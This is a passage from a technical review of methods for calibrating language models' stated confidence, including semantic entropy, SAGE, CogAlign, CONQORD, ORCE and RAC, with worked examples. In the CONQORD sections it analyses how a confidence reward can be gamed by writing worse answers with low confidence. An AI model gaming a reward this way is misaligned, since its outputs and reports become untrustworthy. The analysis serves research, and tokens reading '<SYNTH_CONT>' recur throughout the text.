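Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, solved this by grouping answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. For example, "in 1969" implies "in the 1960s" but the reverse is not true, so these count as different answers. A small language model trained to detect implication judges both directions. They then computed the semantic entropy, which measures how widely the completions spread over the groups:

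semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln p

Here p is the probability of each group. In one of the paper's examples, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy of the three strings is 0.94, but it falls to 0.33 after grouping because the two Paris answers form one group with probability 0.9. If all completions mean the same thing, the entropy after grouping is 0.

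The question with six Paris and four Lyon completions has a semantic entropy of 0.67. Yu and colleagues convert entropy into a confidence between 0 and 1 with the formula e^(−entropy), which gives 0.51 here. This calculation doesn't require a reference answer, but like the success rate, it gives one score for the whole question, so Paris and Lyon receive the same confidence.

The result also depends on how well the judge groups the answers. Kuhn and colleagues checked their judge against 300 hand-labeled answers, and it was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, another set of questions. If errors were independent, a judge with 92.7% accuracy that compared nine rewordings of an answer with the first would wrongly split off at least one about half the time, which would lower the agreement rate. Merging different answers raises the rate. If the judge merged Paris with Lyon,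 all ten completions would have an agreement rate of 1.

Judgments can also be inconsistent with one another. A lenient judge might accept 50 and 52 as the same, and 52 and 54, but not 50 and 54. In Yu and colleagues' procedure, each completion joins the first group whose first member matches it, or else starts a new group. If 52 comes first, all three answers end up in one group, but if 50 comes first, 54 gets its own group. The estimate therefore depends on the order of the completions.

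Sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, changes the rates. At temperature T, the model raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the choice between Paris and Lyon comes down to one token, a 60–40 split at temperature 1 becomes 64–36 at 0.7 and 69–31 at 0.5. Agreement rises even though the model is unchanged. Kuhn and colleagues found that temperature had a significant effect on how well entropy predicted errors, since the samples have to be varied but still accurate. Agreement rates measured at different temperatures are not directly comparable.

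### Training a model to state the group's number

Sampling ten completions for every user question takes a lot of compute. If training can teach the model to state the estimate that the ten completions would have given, it needs only one completion afterwards. Two methods from 2026 do this with training targets more complex than a simple count. Both train the model to match a number, whereas ORCE rewards the order of the confidences.

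*SAGE* (Shi, Zhang and Ye, 2026) starts from a weakness of the most common answer's share. The share is 0.6 for a set of six A's and four B's, and also for a set of six A's and one each of B, C, D and E, although the second set is more scattered. Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, would distinguish the two sets, but its value jumps whenever an answer moves from one group to another. Methods that compare texts by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, are smoother but can treat options A and B, or the numbers 52 and 53, as nearly the same answer.

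SAGE combines the two ideas. It uses embeddings to measure the similarity of every pair of completions from 0 to 1, and multiplies the similarity by 0.8 if their final answers differ. It puts the similarities into a K × K matrix and divides the matrix by K. The uncertainty is the entropy of the matrix's eigenvalues, scaled to between 0 and 1. The eigenvalues behave like the shares in semantic entropy. Identical completions give a single eigenvalue of 1 and an entropy of 0, while completely dissimilar ones give K equal eigenvalues and an entropy of 1. If the completions in the two example groups differ only in their final letters, SAGE gives an uncertainty of 0.14 for the first group and 0.22 for the second.

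Shi and colleagues computed the targets from 20 completions per question at temperature 0.7 and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to state them. The table shows the rank correlation between stated confidence and reliability, where 1 means the two rankings are identical.

| Training target | TriviaQA | MMLU-Pro | MATH-500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, prompting only | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Share of most common answer | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
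| Semantic entropy | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| SAGE | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.46 |

SAGE did clearly better on trivia and on MMLU-Pro's multiple-choice questions. The simple share did slightly better on the mathematics problems of MATH-500, but that test had only 100 questions, too few to show which method is better there.

The calibration results are harder to interpret. On MATH-500, the Brier score fell from 0.36 to 0.02, but this score seems to measure the distance from SAGE's own target rather than from correctness labels. Scoring 0.02 against correctness labels would require almost perfect knowledge of which answers are right, and a correlation of 0.46 is far too low for that. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they align confidence with the model's stability, and that a model can be stable but wrong.

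The experiments may have used a different formula for the target than the printed one, which has a multiplier of 0.8. In the printed formula, a multiplier of 1 can't give a higher uncertainty than a multiplier of 0, because it makes completions with different answers more similar. But the reported average uncertainty on MATH-500 rises from 0.19 with a multiplier of 0 to 0.47 with a multiplier of 1.

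CogAlign, the method of Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Sampling to Cognition*, uses reference answers. It begins with the success rate s from ten completions and adjusts it according to how the wrong answers are spread. Let E be the semantic entropy of the wrong answers divided by ln 10, and let a be the share of completions that abstain. The target is

s + 0.25 × (1 − s) × E, if at least one completion is right

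0.25 × (1 − a) × (1 − E), if none is right

(In the first case, E also counts abstentions as one kind of wrong answer.) The reasoning behind the first line is that four different wrong answers are weaker rivals to the right one than a single wrong answer given four times. The second line gives more confidence to a model that repeats one wrong answer than to one that makes up a new answer each time. Without any abstentions, the formula gives these targets:

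| Ten completions | Success rate | CogAlign target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 right, 4 with the same wrong answer | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 6 right, 4 with different wrong answers | 0.6 | 0.66 |
| 1 right, 9 with the same wrong answer | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 10 with different wrong answers | 0 | 0 |
| 10 with the same wrong answer | 0 | 0.25 |

The problem is in the last row, where a question that the model always gets wrong can receive a higher target than one it sometimes gets right. Li and colleagues do this deliberately, because they want the stated confidence to reflect how firmly the model holds a belief. But a user deciding which answers to accept needs the question that the model sometimes gets right to rank higher.

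The reward is 1 − 2 × |c − target|, plus 0.25 if the answer is right. Because it uses an absolute distance rather than a squared one, training on it can make the model overconfident even when the targets are accurate. Suppose 60% of questions have a target of 1, 40% have a target of 0, and the model can't tell the two kinds apart. The expected distance is 0.6 × (1 − c) + 0.4 × c, which is smallest at c = 1. With a squared distance, the best choice would be c = 0.6.

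CogAlign still improved on untrained confidence. Averaged over six question sets, ECE fell from 25.4% to 6.4% and AUROC rose from 56.5% to 67.3%. To isolate the effect of the adjustment, Li and colleagues also trained with the success rate alone. On the two datasets used for training, Llama-3-8B's ECE fell from 26.5% before training to 10.2% with the success rate and 7.5% with the full target. Its AUROC rose from 59.4% to 61.4% and 64.2%, respectively. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the success rate alone, and the adjustment contributed more than half of the smaller gain in ranking.

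### The case for agreement

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) gives the best argument that how often a model repeats an answer is related to whether the answer is true, which isn't obvious. The paper defines a model's semantic confidence as the share of its sampled answers that have the most common meaning. The model is semantically calibrated if, for example, the most common answer is right for 70% of the questions where this share is 70%.

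Nakkiran and colleagues' theory concerns base models, which have only learned to predict the next token of existing text. Suppose that on questions where a base model gives its top answer a probability of 0.7, that answer is right only 60% of the time. The training loss is a logarithmic score, so moving some probability from the top answer to the others on all these questions would lower it. A well-trained model should have no such easy improvement left. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss.

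The harder step is to show that the model can learn the adjustment. It writes one token at a time, so to make the answer "Paris" less likely overall, however it is worded, it must have some idea at the first token of how likely it is to give that answer. The theory therefore predicts that a model will be calibrated when it can estimate the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, even if it doesn't know which answer is right. The proof of this part is incomplete, and the argument relies partly on experiments.

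Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two mathematics and two factual datasets. For each question they sampled 50 completions at temperature 1, with five worked examples in the prompt. They used a language model to extract and group the answers where simple matching wasn't enough. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence. This was true even of models with under a billion parameters, so a model doesn't need to be very accurate for the agreement among its completions to be informative.

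Step-by-step reasoning often broke this calibration on mathematics. A model usually can't predict its final answer before reasoning through the problem, so the theory no longer applies. On GSM8K, base models that reasoned were underconfident because their most common answer was almost always right but only slightly more frequent than the next most common one. The researchers also trained small add-ons to predict each model's distribution of answers without the reasoning. Models whose add-ons predicted poorly tended to be poorly calibrated.

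Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem for these methods because it removes the incentive to give answers in proportion to their chances of being right. Suppose Paris has a 0.6 chance of being right and Lyon has 0.4. A model that answers Paris 60% of the time and Lyon 40% gets an average correctness reward of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, while one that always answers Paris gets 0.6. Training on correctness alone therefore favors an agreement rate of 1, however likely the answer is to be right.

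The evidence on trained models fits this reasoning. Nakkiran and colleagues found that many of the instruction-tuned models they tested were miscalibrated, typically overconfident. They also found that the base Mistral-7B model and a version with supervised training on example responses were better calibrated than a version trained further on human-style preferences between responses. That further training did not use a proper score. *BaseCal* (2026) likewise found that models from three families were consistently worse calibrated after post-training.

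Even where the theory holds, it covers only the most common answer. If a share of 0.6 is calibrated, top answers with that share, such as Paris, are correct 60% of the time. Lyon then has at most a 40% chance of being correct, and less if the correct answer is sometimes neither city. Nakkiran and colleagues also expect exceptions on questions about common human misconceptions, where typical text is a poor guide to the truth.

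Agreement still ranks answers better than chance in post-trained models. Yu and colleagues tested entropy-based confidence on three such models over four question sets. Average AUROCs were between 0.74 and 0.79, and average ECEs were between 0.17 and 0.26. They then trained the models to make agreement more informative by adding a bonus to the correctness reward. A right completion earned more if others agreed with it, and a wrong one earned more if others disagreed. This raised average AUROC to between 0.80 and 0.87 and lowered ECE to between 0.11 and 0.13. The method needs reference answers only during training.

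A small test suggests that stated confidence can sometimes predict correctness better than agreement between completions, without any extra samples. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models the same 100 TriviaQA questions. Stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94, while agreement with three further completions had 0.77 and 0.79. Ties probably explain part of the gap, because three completions allow only four levels of agreement. The models also made only nine and eight errors. But all three extra completions supported the wrong answer in four of the nine errors and two of the eight.

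## Rewards for matching the order of confidence to the order of quality: CONQORD and ORCE

SAGE and CogAlign train a model to match one number per question. A developer can instead use such estimates only to rank answers by how much confidence they deserve, and reward the model when its stated confidences follow the same order. Tao, Yao and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt at this in *When to Trust LLMs*, with a method called CONQORD. In training, they scored each response with a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two responses people prefer, and did not use correctness labels.

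### The first attempt made the answers worse

Tao and colleagues began with one reward model for both quality and confidence. They took pairs of responses from the Helpful and Harmless dataset, where people had marked the better response in each pair, and attached a confidence to every response. An example counted as good if the better response had a confidence of 0.9 or the worse one had 0.1, and as bad if these confidences were swapped. The reward model learned to score the good examples higher. They then trained Llama-2 7B, a small open model from Meta, to earn high scores. For this they used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method that uses an extra network to predict rewards.

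ECE fell, but so did accuracy on both test sets. A bad answer with a confidence of 0.1 was as good a training example as a good answer with a confidence of 0.9, and bad answers are easier to write. The Brier penalty without a correctness term has the same weakness. Tao and colleagues also point out that the training examples used only extreme confidences, so the reward model may have learned to treat confidence as having only two values.

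### CONQORD's reward for pairs

CONQORD splits the reward in two. A quality model gives each response a score Q without considering confidence. The alignment reward for answer i then compares it with every other answer j:

Aᵢ = Σ (cᵢ − cⱼ) × (Qᵢ − Qⱼ)

Each product is positive if the better of the two answers has the higher confidence, and negative if it has the lower one. The full reward is Qᵢ + αAᵢ, with α = 0.4 in the main experiments.

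Suppose three answers have quality scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Confidences | Order | Alignment rewards | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 | Correct | 1.5, 0.6, 1.5 | 3.6 |
| 1.0, 0.6, 0.0 | Correct | 2.4, 1.0, 2.6 | 6.0 |
| 1.0, 0.0, 0.1 | Last two reversed | 2.8, 0.9, 1.7 | 5.4 |

CONQORD's reward depends on more than the order, even though the "ord" in its name stands for "order-preserving". The first two rows have the same order but different rewards. The third row has a mistake in its order but a higher reward than the first, because its confidences are further apart.

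Some algebra shows what the reward measures. With n answers, multiplying out the products gives

Aᵢ = n·cᵢQᵢ − cᵢ·ΣQⱼ − Qᵢ·Σcⱼ + ΣcⱼQⱼ

If we write each sum as n times a mean and collect the terms, this becomes

Aᵢ = n × [(cᵢ − mean c) × (Qᵢ − mean Q) + covariance of c and Q]

The covariance is the same for every answer in the batch. The other term is the answer's own contribution, which is large when its confidence and quality are both far above average or both far below. Summing Aᵢ over the batch gives 2n² times the covariance, so CONQORD rewards covariance rather than rank.

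The multiplied-out formula also shows that if one answer's confidence rises and nothing else changes, the reward changes at the rate n(Qᵢ − mean Q), which is the same at every confidence. The best confidence is therefore 1 for an answer of above-average quality and 0 for one of below-average quality, so CONQORD fails the expected-reward test. For example, suppose Q were the correctness label and 40% of the answers in the batch were right. The expected reward would be highest at a confidence of 1 for an answer with a 0.45 chance of being right, and at 0 for an answer with a 0.35 chance.

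### Weak points in the quality score

The quality model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt. Its training loss is

loss = −ln σ(Q(better) − Q(worse)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

Adding 5 to the scores of both responses doesn't change this loss. Training therefore constrains the difference between the scores of responses to the same prompt, but it doesn't directly constrain how scores for different prompts compare. CONQORD compares answers across a whole batch, where most pairs presumably come from different prompts. If answers to one question tend to get high scores, training could raise the model's confidence in all of them, including the wrong ones. The scores reflect helpfulness and harmlessness as well as correctness.

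A single outlier can reverse the reward's effect on other answers, although Tao and colleagues describe the reward as robust to outliers. If 31 quality scores in a batch of 32 are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the last is −10, the outlier lowers the mean from 0 to about −0.31. Answers scoring between −0.31 and 0, about a sixth of the batch, are then above average, so the reward pushes their confidence up instead of down.

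*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* found that the reward models used in PPO give higher scores to responses that state high confidence, regardless of their quality. CONQORD's quality model should avoid this bias if the response text leaves out the confidence, because it scores only the question and the response.

The alignment reward can also outweigh the quality reward, because it is summed over the other answers in the batch. Suppose the other 31 answers have an average confidence of 0.8 and an average quality of 1. If the model replaces an answer of quality 1 at confidence 0.8 with one of quality −2 at confidence 0, it loses 3 points of quality reward. But its alignment reward rises by 31 × (0 − 0.8) × (−2 − 1) = 74.4, or 29.8 after multiplying by α. The paper's formula therefore still allows the shortcut that spoiled the first attempt. If the alignment reward were averaged instead of summed,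 the gain would be only 0.96, less than the 3 points lost.

In practice, the model did not come to rely on the shortcut. Tao and colleagues found that as they raised α from 0 to 1, ECE fell and accuracy hardly changed.

### A low ECE with a weak order

Tao and colleagues tested CONQORD on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tend to elicit common human errors. GPT-4 graded the answers. The table compares each model before and after CONQORD training. Spearman correlation measures how well the order of the confidences matches that of the correctness labels, where 0 means no relationship and higher is better.

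| Model | ECE | Spearman correlation | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.633 → 0.186 | 0.016 → 0.110 | 23.9% → 23.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.338 → 0.023 | 0.033 → 0.151 | 32.4% → 32.9% |
| Zephyr 7B | 0.213 → 0.147 | 0.381 → 0.410 | 42.1% → 37.0% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.589 → 0.494 | 0.062 → 0.179 | 30.5% → 30.1% |

Calibration improved in all four models, and three of them maintained their accuracy. But the gains in ordering confidence by quality are small for a method that rewards this ordering. Mistral's ECE of 0.023 is close to perfect, but its correlation of 0.151 corresponds to an AUROC of at most 0.59.

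A simple example shows how a model can produce both numbers. Suppose it gives half of its answers a confidence of 0.26 and the other half 0.40, and exactly 26% and 40% of them are right. Its ECE is 0, but its Spearman correlation is 0.15 and its AUROC is 0.58. The model knows that it is right about a third of the time, and it can barely tell which third. The correlation cannot be much higher when calibrated confidences lie so close together. For a perfectly calibrated model, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between confidence and correctness is

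standard deviation of the confidences ÷ standard deviation of the labels

In the example, this is 0.07 ÷ 0.47. To get a high correlation while staying calibrated, a model has to find some answers that are nearly always right and others that are nearly always wrong.

Most of the improvement in ECE can come from lowering confidence on all answers. If the untrained Llama-2 7B, which had an accuracy of 24%, was overconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence was 0.87. After training, its mean confidence was at most 0.42, because ECE is never smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy.

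CONQORD doesn't reward a particular level of confidence, because adding the same amount to every confidence leaves the differences in its formula unchanged. But when a model starts near 0.9 on everything, its confidence in above-average answers can rise only a little, while its confidence in below-average ones can fall a lot, so the mean drops. This helped on TruthfulQA, because the models were usually wrong. On questions that a model gets right 90% of the time, the same drop could make its calibration worse.

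The results on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, suggest that some models also used very few confidence values. For Llama-2 7B and Mistral after training, Tao and colleagues report Pearson and Spearman correlations identical to four decimal places. This always happens when a model states only two different confidences, and otherwise only by accident. The correlations also match for the untrained Llama-2 models, so training may not have caused this. Mistral's confidences were not mostly 0 and 1, since its ECE on these questions was only 0.028 with an accuracy of 35%. PPO training included a penalty for moving away from the original model, which may have stopped the reward from pushing the confidences to the extremes.

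Prompting alone sometimes gave a better order of confidence than CONQORD did. When Llama-2 7B reasoned step by step before stating a confidence, its correlation on Natural Questions was 0.302, compared with 0.182 after CONQORD. On TruthfulQA, step-by-step prompting also gave Llama-2 13B a lower ECE than CONQORD did (0.370 against 0.494) and much higher accuracy (51% against 30%).

CONQORD's confidences were still useful for deciding when to retrieve documents. Tao and colleagues retrieved them only for questions where confidence was below a threshold, 0.8 for TruthfulQA and 0.7 for Natural Questions. Retrieval clearly improved low-confidence answers, but it sometimes made high-confidence answers worse by adding misleading text.

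### Spearman correlation as a reward

A developer can remove CONQORD's dependence on raw values by replacing each confidence and each quality estimate with its rank. The covariance of the ranks, divided by their standard deviations, is Spearman correlation. An outlier such as the quality score of −10 then simply takes last place. When there are no ties, an equivalent formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

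Here d is the difference between an answer's two ranks. Suppose five questions have the following success rates and stated confidences.

| Success rate | Rank | Confidence | Rank | d² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.6 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.8 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 0.4 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 |

The squares add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Swapping the second and third confidences puts those two questions in the right order and raises ρ to 0.9. Halving all five original confidences lowers their mean from 0.65 to 0.325, compared with a mean success rate of 0.5, but leaves ρ at 0.8. A reward based on Spearman correlation therefore can't calibrate a model by itself.

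Using ranks also removes the incentive to state only 0 or 1. CONQORD rewards raising the confidence of every above-average answer to 1, even if other answers already have a confidence of 1. In a ranking, an answer can move up only by passing another, which lowers the correlation if the other answer is better.

Like AUROC, Spearman correlation gives a mistake the same weight wherever it occurs in the list. If the five questions start in perfect order, swapping either the top two or the bottom two lowers ρ to 0.9.

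It also gives high scores to very coarse confidences. Suppose a large pool of questions have success rates that are all different, and the model gives one confidence to the better half and a lower one to the rest. Tied answers share their average rank. Measured from 0 to 1, the two groups have average ranks of 0.75 and 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The success rates themselves have ranks spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 1/√12, or 0.289. Because each group's rank is the average of its members' true ranks, the correlation is the ratio of the two standard deviations, 0.25 ÷ 0.289 = 0.87. For k groups of equal size in the right order, it is

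ρ = √(1 − 1/k²)

The next table assumes that the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Confidence values used | Spearman correlation | Error rate in the top group | C@5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.87 | 25% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.98 | 10% | 0% |
| 10 | 0.995 | 5% | 10% |
| All different | 1 | – | 10% |

A model that uses only five confidence values gets 98% of the highest possible reward, but a user who tolerates 5% errors can't accept any of its answers. With ten values, the user can accept a tenth of the answers, but the correlation rises by only 0.015. Models already tend to state a few round numbers, and this reward does little to change that.

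### How ORCE uses the ranking

In *ORCE*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) use a rank-based objective of this kind. They argue that training answers and confidence together can damage accuracy, so they separate the two. The model first writes an answer. A second step then estimates confidence from the question and the finished answer, and only this step receives the confidence training. They estimate each answer's chance of being correct from several sampled completions, and the training rewards higher confidence for answers with higher estimates.

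According to Rodriguez and Rohrbach, ORCE trains a separate confidence model, first by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to imitate example outputs, and then by direct preference optimization (DPO). Each preference depends on how much a stated confidence contributes to the Spearman correlation between confidence and success rate.

DPO trains a model directly on pairs of outputs to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It doesn't require a reward model or new samples during training. For each pair,

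loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(p(preferred) ÷ p₀(preferred)) − ln(p(rejected) ÷ p₀(rejected))])

Here p is the probability the model now gives an output, and p₀ is the probability it gave before DPO began. The loss falls when the preferred output gains probability relative to the rejected one. The constant β controls how far the model moves from its starting point.

In ORCE, the prompt would contain a question and its fixed answer, and the two outputs would be different confidences. Suppose the confidence model has produced both 0.6 and 0.85 for the question with a success rate of 0.7 in the example above. With the other four confidences unchanged, a confidence of 0.6 gives a correlation of 0.8, and 0.85 gives 0.9, so 0.85 is the preferred output. At the start of training, p equals p₀ and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of 0.85 and halves that of 0.6, the loss falls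 to 0.63 with β = 0.1. The pair 0.85 and 0.9 would give no preference, because both put the question in second place.

These preferences can become outdated because each one depends on the confidences for the other questions. If the confidence model later lowers its confidence on the third question from 0.8 to 0.55, then 0.6 is high enough for second place, and there is no longer a reason to prefer 0.85. A developer can rebuild the pairs during training, but this requires more sampling.

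Rodriguez and Rohrbach object that one prediction's contribution to the correlation of a whole set is a diluted training signal. The formula for ρ supports this objection, since moving the best answer to the bottom of a perfectly ordered pool of n answers lowers ρ by 6/(n + 1). In a pool of five, ρ falls from 1 to 0, but in a pool of 384 it falls by only 0.016. The objection is strongest when the change in correlation is itself the reward, as in their reimplementation of ORCE within GRPO. DPO uses only which of two outputs is better, so a difference of 0.001 can count as much as one of 0.1. This avoids the dilution but makes DPO more sensitive to noise, since small errors in the estimated success rates can reverse a preference.

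The preference stage may be needed because imitation alone doesn't teach a model that confidences form a scale. *LoVeC* (2025) examined which numbers a model gave the highest probability when it was about to state a confidence from 0 to 10. After supervised fine-tuning, 0 could rank high even when 10 was the most likely number. Reinforcement learning, especially GRPO, gave a more sensible order, in which numbers close to the most likely one were more probable than distant ones. This was a case study of individual predictions, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

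Using DPO to train confidence doesn't always work well. *Direct Confidence Alignment* (Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues, 2025) used it to bring a model's stated confidence closer to the probabilities the model gave its own tokens, and the results varied between models. Its target also differed from ORCE's, since token probabilities can be a poor guide to correctness.

According to ORCE's abstract, the method improved calibration and the prediction of failures on reasoning and knowledge tests, while accuracy stayed largely the same. The abstract doesn't include the size of these improvements. The better calibration can't come from the rank correlation alone, because rank correlation ignores the level of confidence. It most likely comes from the supervised stage, where the model can learn from examples what a typical confidence should be.

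In one experiment, a different rank-based reward showed no clear advantage over the Brier score. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on recorded attempts at WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent must find and buy a requested product. At each step, the model stated its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed. The ranking reward compared this confidence with running averages for the steps of successful and failed attempts.

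| Reward for confidence | AUROC | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brier | 0.864 | 0.822–0.903 |
| Ranking | 0.845 | 0.791–0.894 |
| None (task reward only) | 0.559 | 0.479–0.636 |
| No training | 0.502 | 0.465–0.542 |

Three other rewards that scored each confidence against the outcome, and one based on decisions, also gave results between 0.820 and 0.882. The intervals are too wide to rule out a modest difference, and they understate the uncertainty because steps from the same attempt share an outcome. But the choice of reward mattered much less than having one, and less than the rule for computing advantages. When Hathidara combined the ranking reward with a bonus for avoiding extreme confidences, GRPO reached AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.68 in two runs. A variant that compares each completion only with the others in its group reached 0.80 and 0.88.

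### What fixing the answer protects

A reward based only on Spearman correlation doesn't favor correct answers. If one model wrote both the answers and the confidences, it could get a high correlation by making some of its answers wrong and giving those low confidence. ORCE prevents this because its confidence training can't change the answers.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues also reward only the confidence tokens, but they use one model for both answers and confidence, and present this integration as an advantage over methods that separate the two tasks. Each confidence update changes the same weights that write the next answer, so answers could still drift, which wouldn't happen with a separate confidence model. Accuracy held steady in their TriviaQA experiment.

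Models may also be worse at judging their answers while they are still working on them. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) found that asking a model to reason through a problem and state its confidence at the same time made its calibration worse. The paper also found one direction in the internal activations of three open models that tracked calibration and another that tracked stated confidence. The two directions were at right angles in all three models and on all four datasets. A model's activations can therefore contain information about its reliability that it doesn't use when stating its confidence, and a separate training step could bring that information out.

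However, RLCR trains the two tasks together with little loss of accuracy because its reward includes a correctness term. The case for holding the answer fixed is therefore strongest for rewards without such a term, including Spearman correlation.

Another option is to keep one model and give different rewards to different parts of the completion. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) has the model state its confidence first and then answer. It trains the confidence part towards the success rate of the group of completions and uses the correctness label as the reward for the answer part. This also keeps the confidence reward from favoring bad answers directly, and the user learns the confidence before the model spends any computing time on an answer. But the model can't take its answer into account when it states its confidence.

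### What fixing the answer costs

The most obvious drawback is that confidence training can't improve the answers. A developer can train the answering model for correctness first and add confidence afterwards. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the Rewarding Doubt procedure this way. But RLVR makes a model's answers more uniform, so many questions will have estimated success rates of exactly 0 or 1. Questions with the same rate are tied, and a rank correlation can't be used to train the confidence model to order them.

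A separate model also has to run alongside the first. Luo and colleagues give this as one reason their method uses stated confidence, which is trained in the same update as the answer and needs no extra components. Rodriguez and Rohrbach estimate that running a separate classifier doubles the computation for each answer. The increase could be much smaller for a confidence model that writes only a number, because reading a finished answer takes less computation than writing a long chain of reasoning. The developer still has to store and serve a second model, and probably retrain it whenever the answering model changes.

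A more serious concern is that a separate judge may not work well on unfamiliar questions. Rodriguez and Rohrbach tested the classifier that Damani and colleagues had trained to judge an RLVR model's mathematical solutions. On mathematics, a user who tolerated 5% errors could accept 33.6% of the answers, compared with 0.8% for RLCR. On general knowledge and reasoning questions, the classifier's share fell to 1.5%, below RLCR's 4.9%. ORCE might generalize better because, unlike the classifier, it writes its confidence as a number and is trained on ranks. But the result shows that a judge can learn to recognize correct answers in one subject without learning much that carries over to others.

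The second step may also have less information than the first. If it reads only the question and the final answer, it misses hesitations, failed checks and abandoned approaches in the reasoning. A related measure, the probability a model gives to the tokens of an answer, is sensitive to such choices. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer, its stated confidence and its label fixed, and varied how they measured each score. They point out that this probability depends on the text before the answer, so the same answer can appear more or less certain in a different context.

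The largest limitation comes from the target rather than from the separation. If the estimate of correctness is the success rate, as Rodriguez and Rohrbach describe, Paris and Lyon in the earlier example have the same target, so the correlation is highest when they rank equally. The confidence model reads the answer and might recognize Lyon as a mistake, but lowering its confidence would reduce the reward. A target that gave each answer its own correctness label would reward lower confidence in Lyon.

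## Ranking answers to the same question: RAC and CAPO

A reward can favor lower confidence in Lyon by comparing each right completion with each wrong one to the same question. Six Paris completions and four Lyon ones make 24 pairs. The question's difficulty can't explain why one completion in a pair is right and the other wrong, since it is the same for both. GRPO already grades groups of completions to the same question, so making the pairs requires no extra labels. Two methods from 2026, RAC and CAPO, train on these pairs.

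Ranking answers to one question is a different ability from ranking answers to different questions. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, imagine a model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. Its confidence is 0.95 in every answer to an easy question and 0.05 in every answer to a hard one. This model is perfectly calibrated, and if the two kinds of question are equally common, its AUROC is 0.95. But its confidence can't help anyone choose between two answers to the same question.

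They measured this ability in nine open models with 30 completions per question. Their measure, within-question discrimination, takes all pairs of one right and one wrong completion for the same question, and is the share of those pairs in which the right completion has the higher confidence. They also used each kind of confidence to weight the completions in a vote, and counted how many completions an unweighted vote needed to match a weighted vote with ten.

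| Source of confidence | ECE after rescaling | Right-wrong pairs in order | Completions saved by weighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model states 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Model states 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Probability of the response's text | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| Probability of "1" when asked to state 0 or 1 | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The best-calibrated confidence measure was the worst at ranking answers to the same question, and it saved the fewest completions. Even the best measure ranked more than a third of pairs incorrectly, so there is plenty of room for training to improve the ranking.

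### RAC's penalty for pairs

Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, trained models that answer questions about images. Their method, RAC, has the model write its reasoning, an answer and a confidence. For each pair of one right and one wrong completion to the same question, the loss is

max(0, 0.05 − (c_right − c_wrong))

This is zero once the right completion leads by at least 0.05. The loss for a question is the average over all its pairs of one right and one wrong completion.

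Suppose three of eight completions are right, which makes 15 pairs.

| Completion | Confidence | Sum of losses from its pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Right | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Right | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Wrong | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Wrong | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Wrong | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| Wrong | 0.40 | 0 |
| Wrong | 0.20 | 0 |

The right completion at 0.60 is below the wrong ones at 0.90 and 0.70, which gives losses of 0.35 and 0.15. It is only 0.02 above the wrong one at 0.58, which adds a loss of 0.03. The 15 losses total 0.73, so the average is 0.049.

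Cui and colleagues turn these sums into a penalty on each completion, which they weight at 0.2 and use alongside the correctness reward. If they subtract the sums without further scaling, the wrong completion at 0.90 loses 0.11. The penalty encourages higher confidence in right completions and lower confidence in wrong ones, but it doesn't directly encourage right answers. Each pair's loss counts against both of its completions, so the total penalty is the same for right completions as for wrong ones. Here, before weighting, the penalty averages 0.24 for the three right completions and 0.15 for the five wrong ones.

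This loss depends only on the gaps between confidences. A model that is right 40% of the time and states 0.95 when it is right and 0.85 when it is wrong has a loss of zero, although its ECE is 0.53.

### Lower confidence on damaged images

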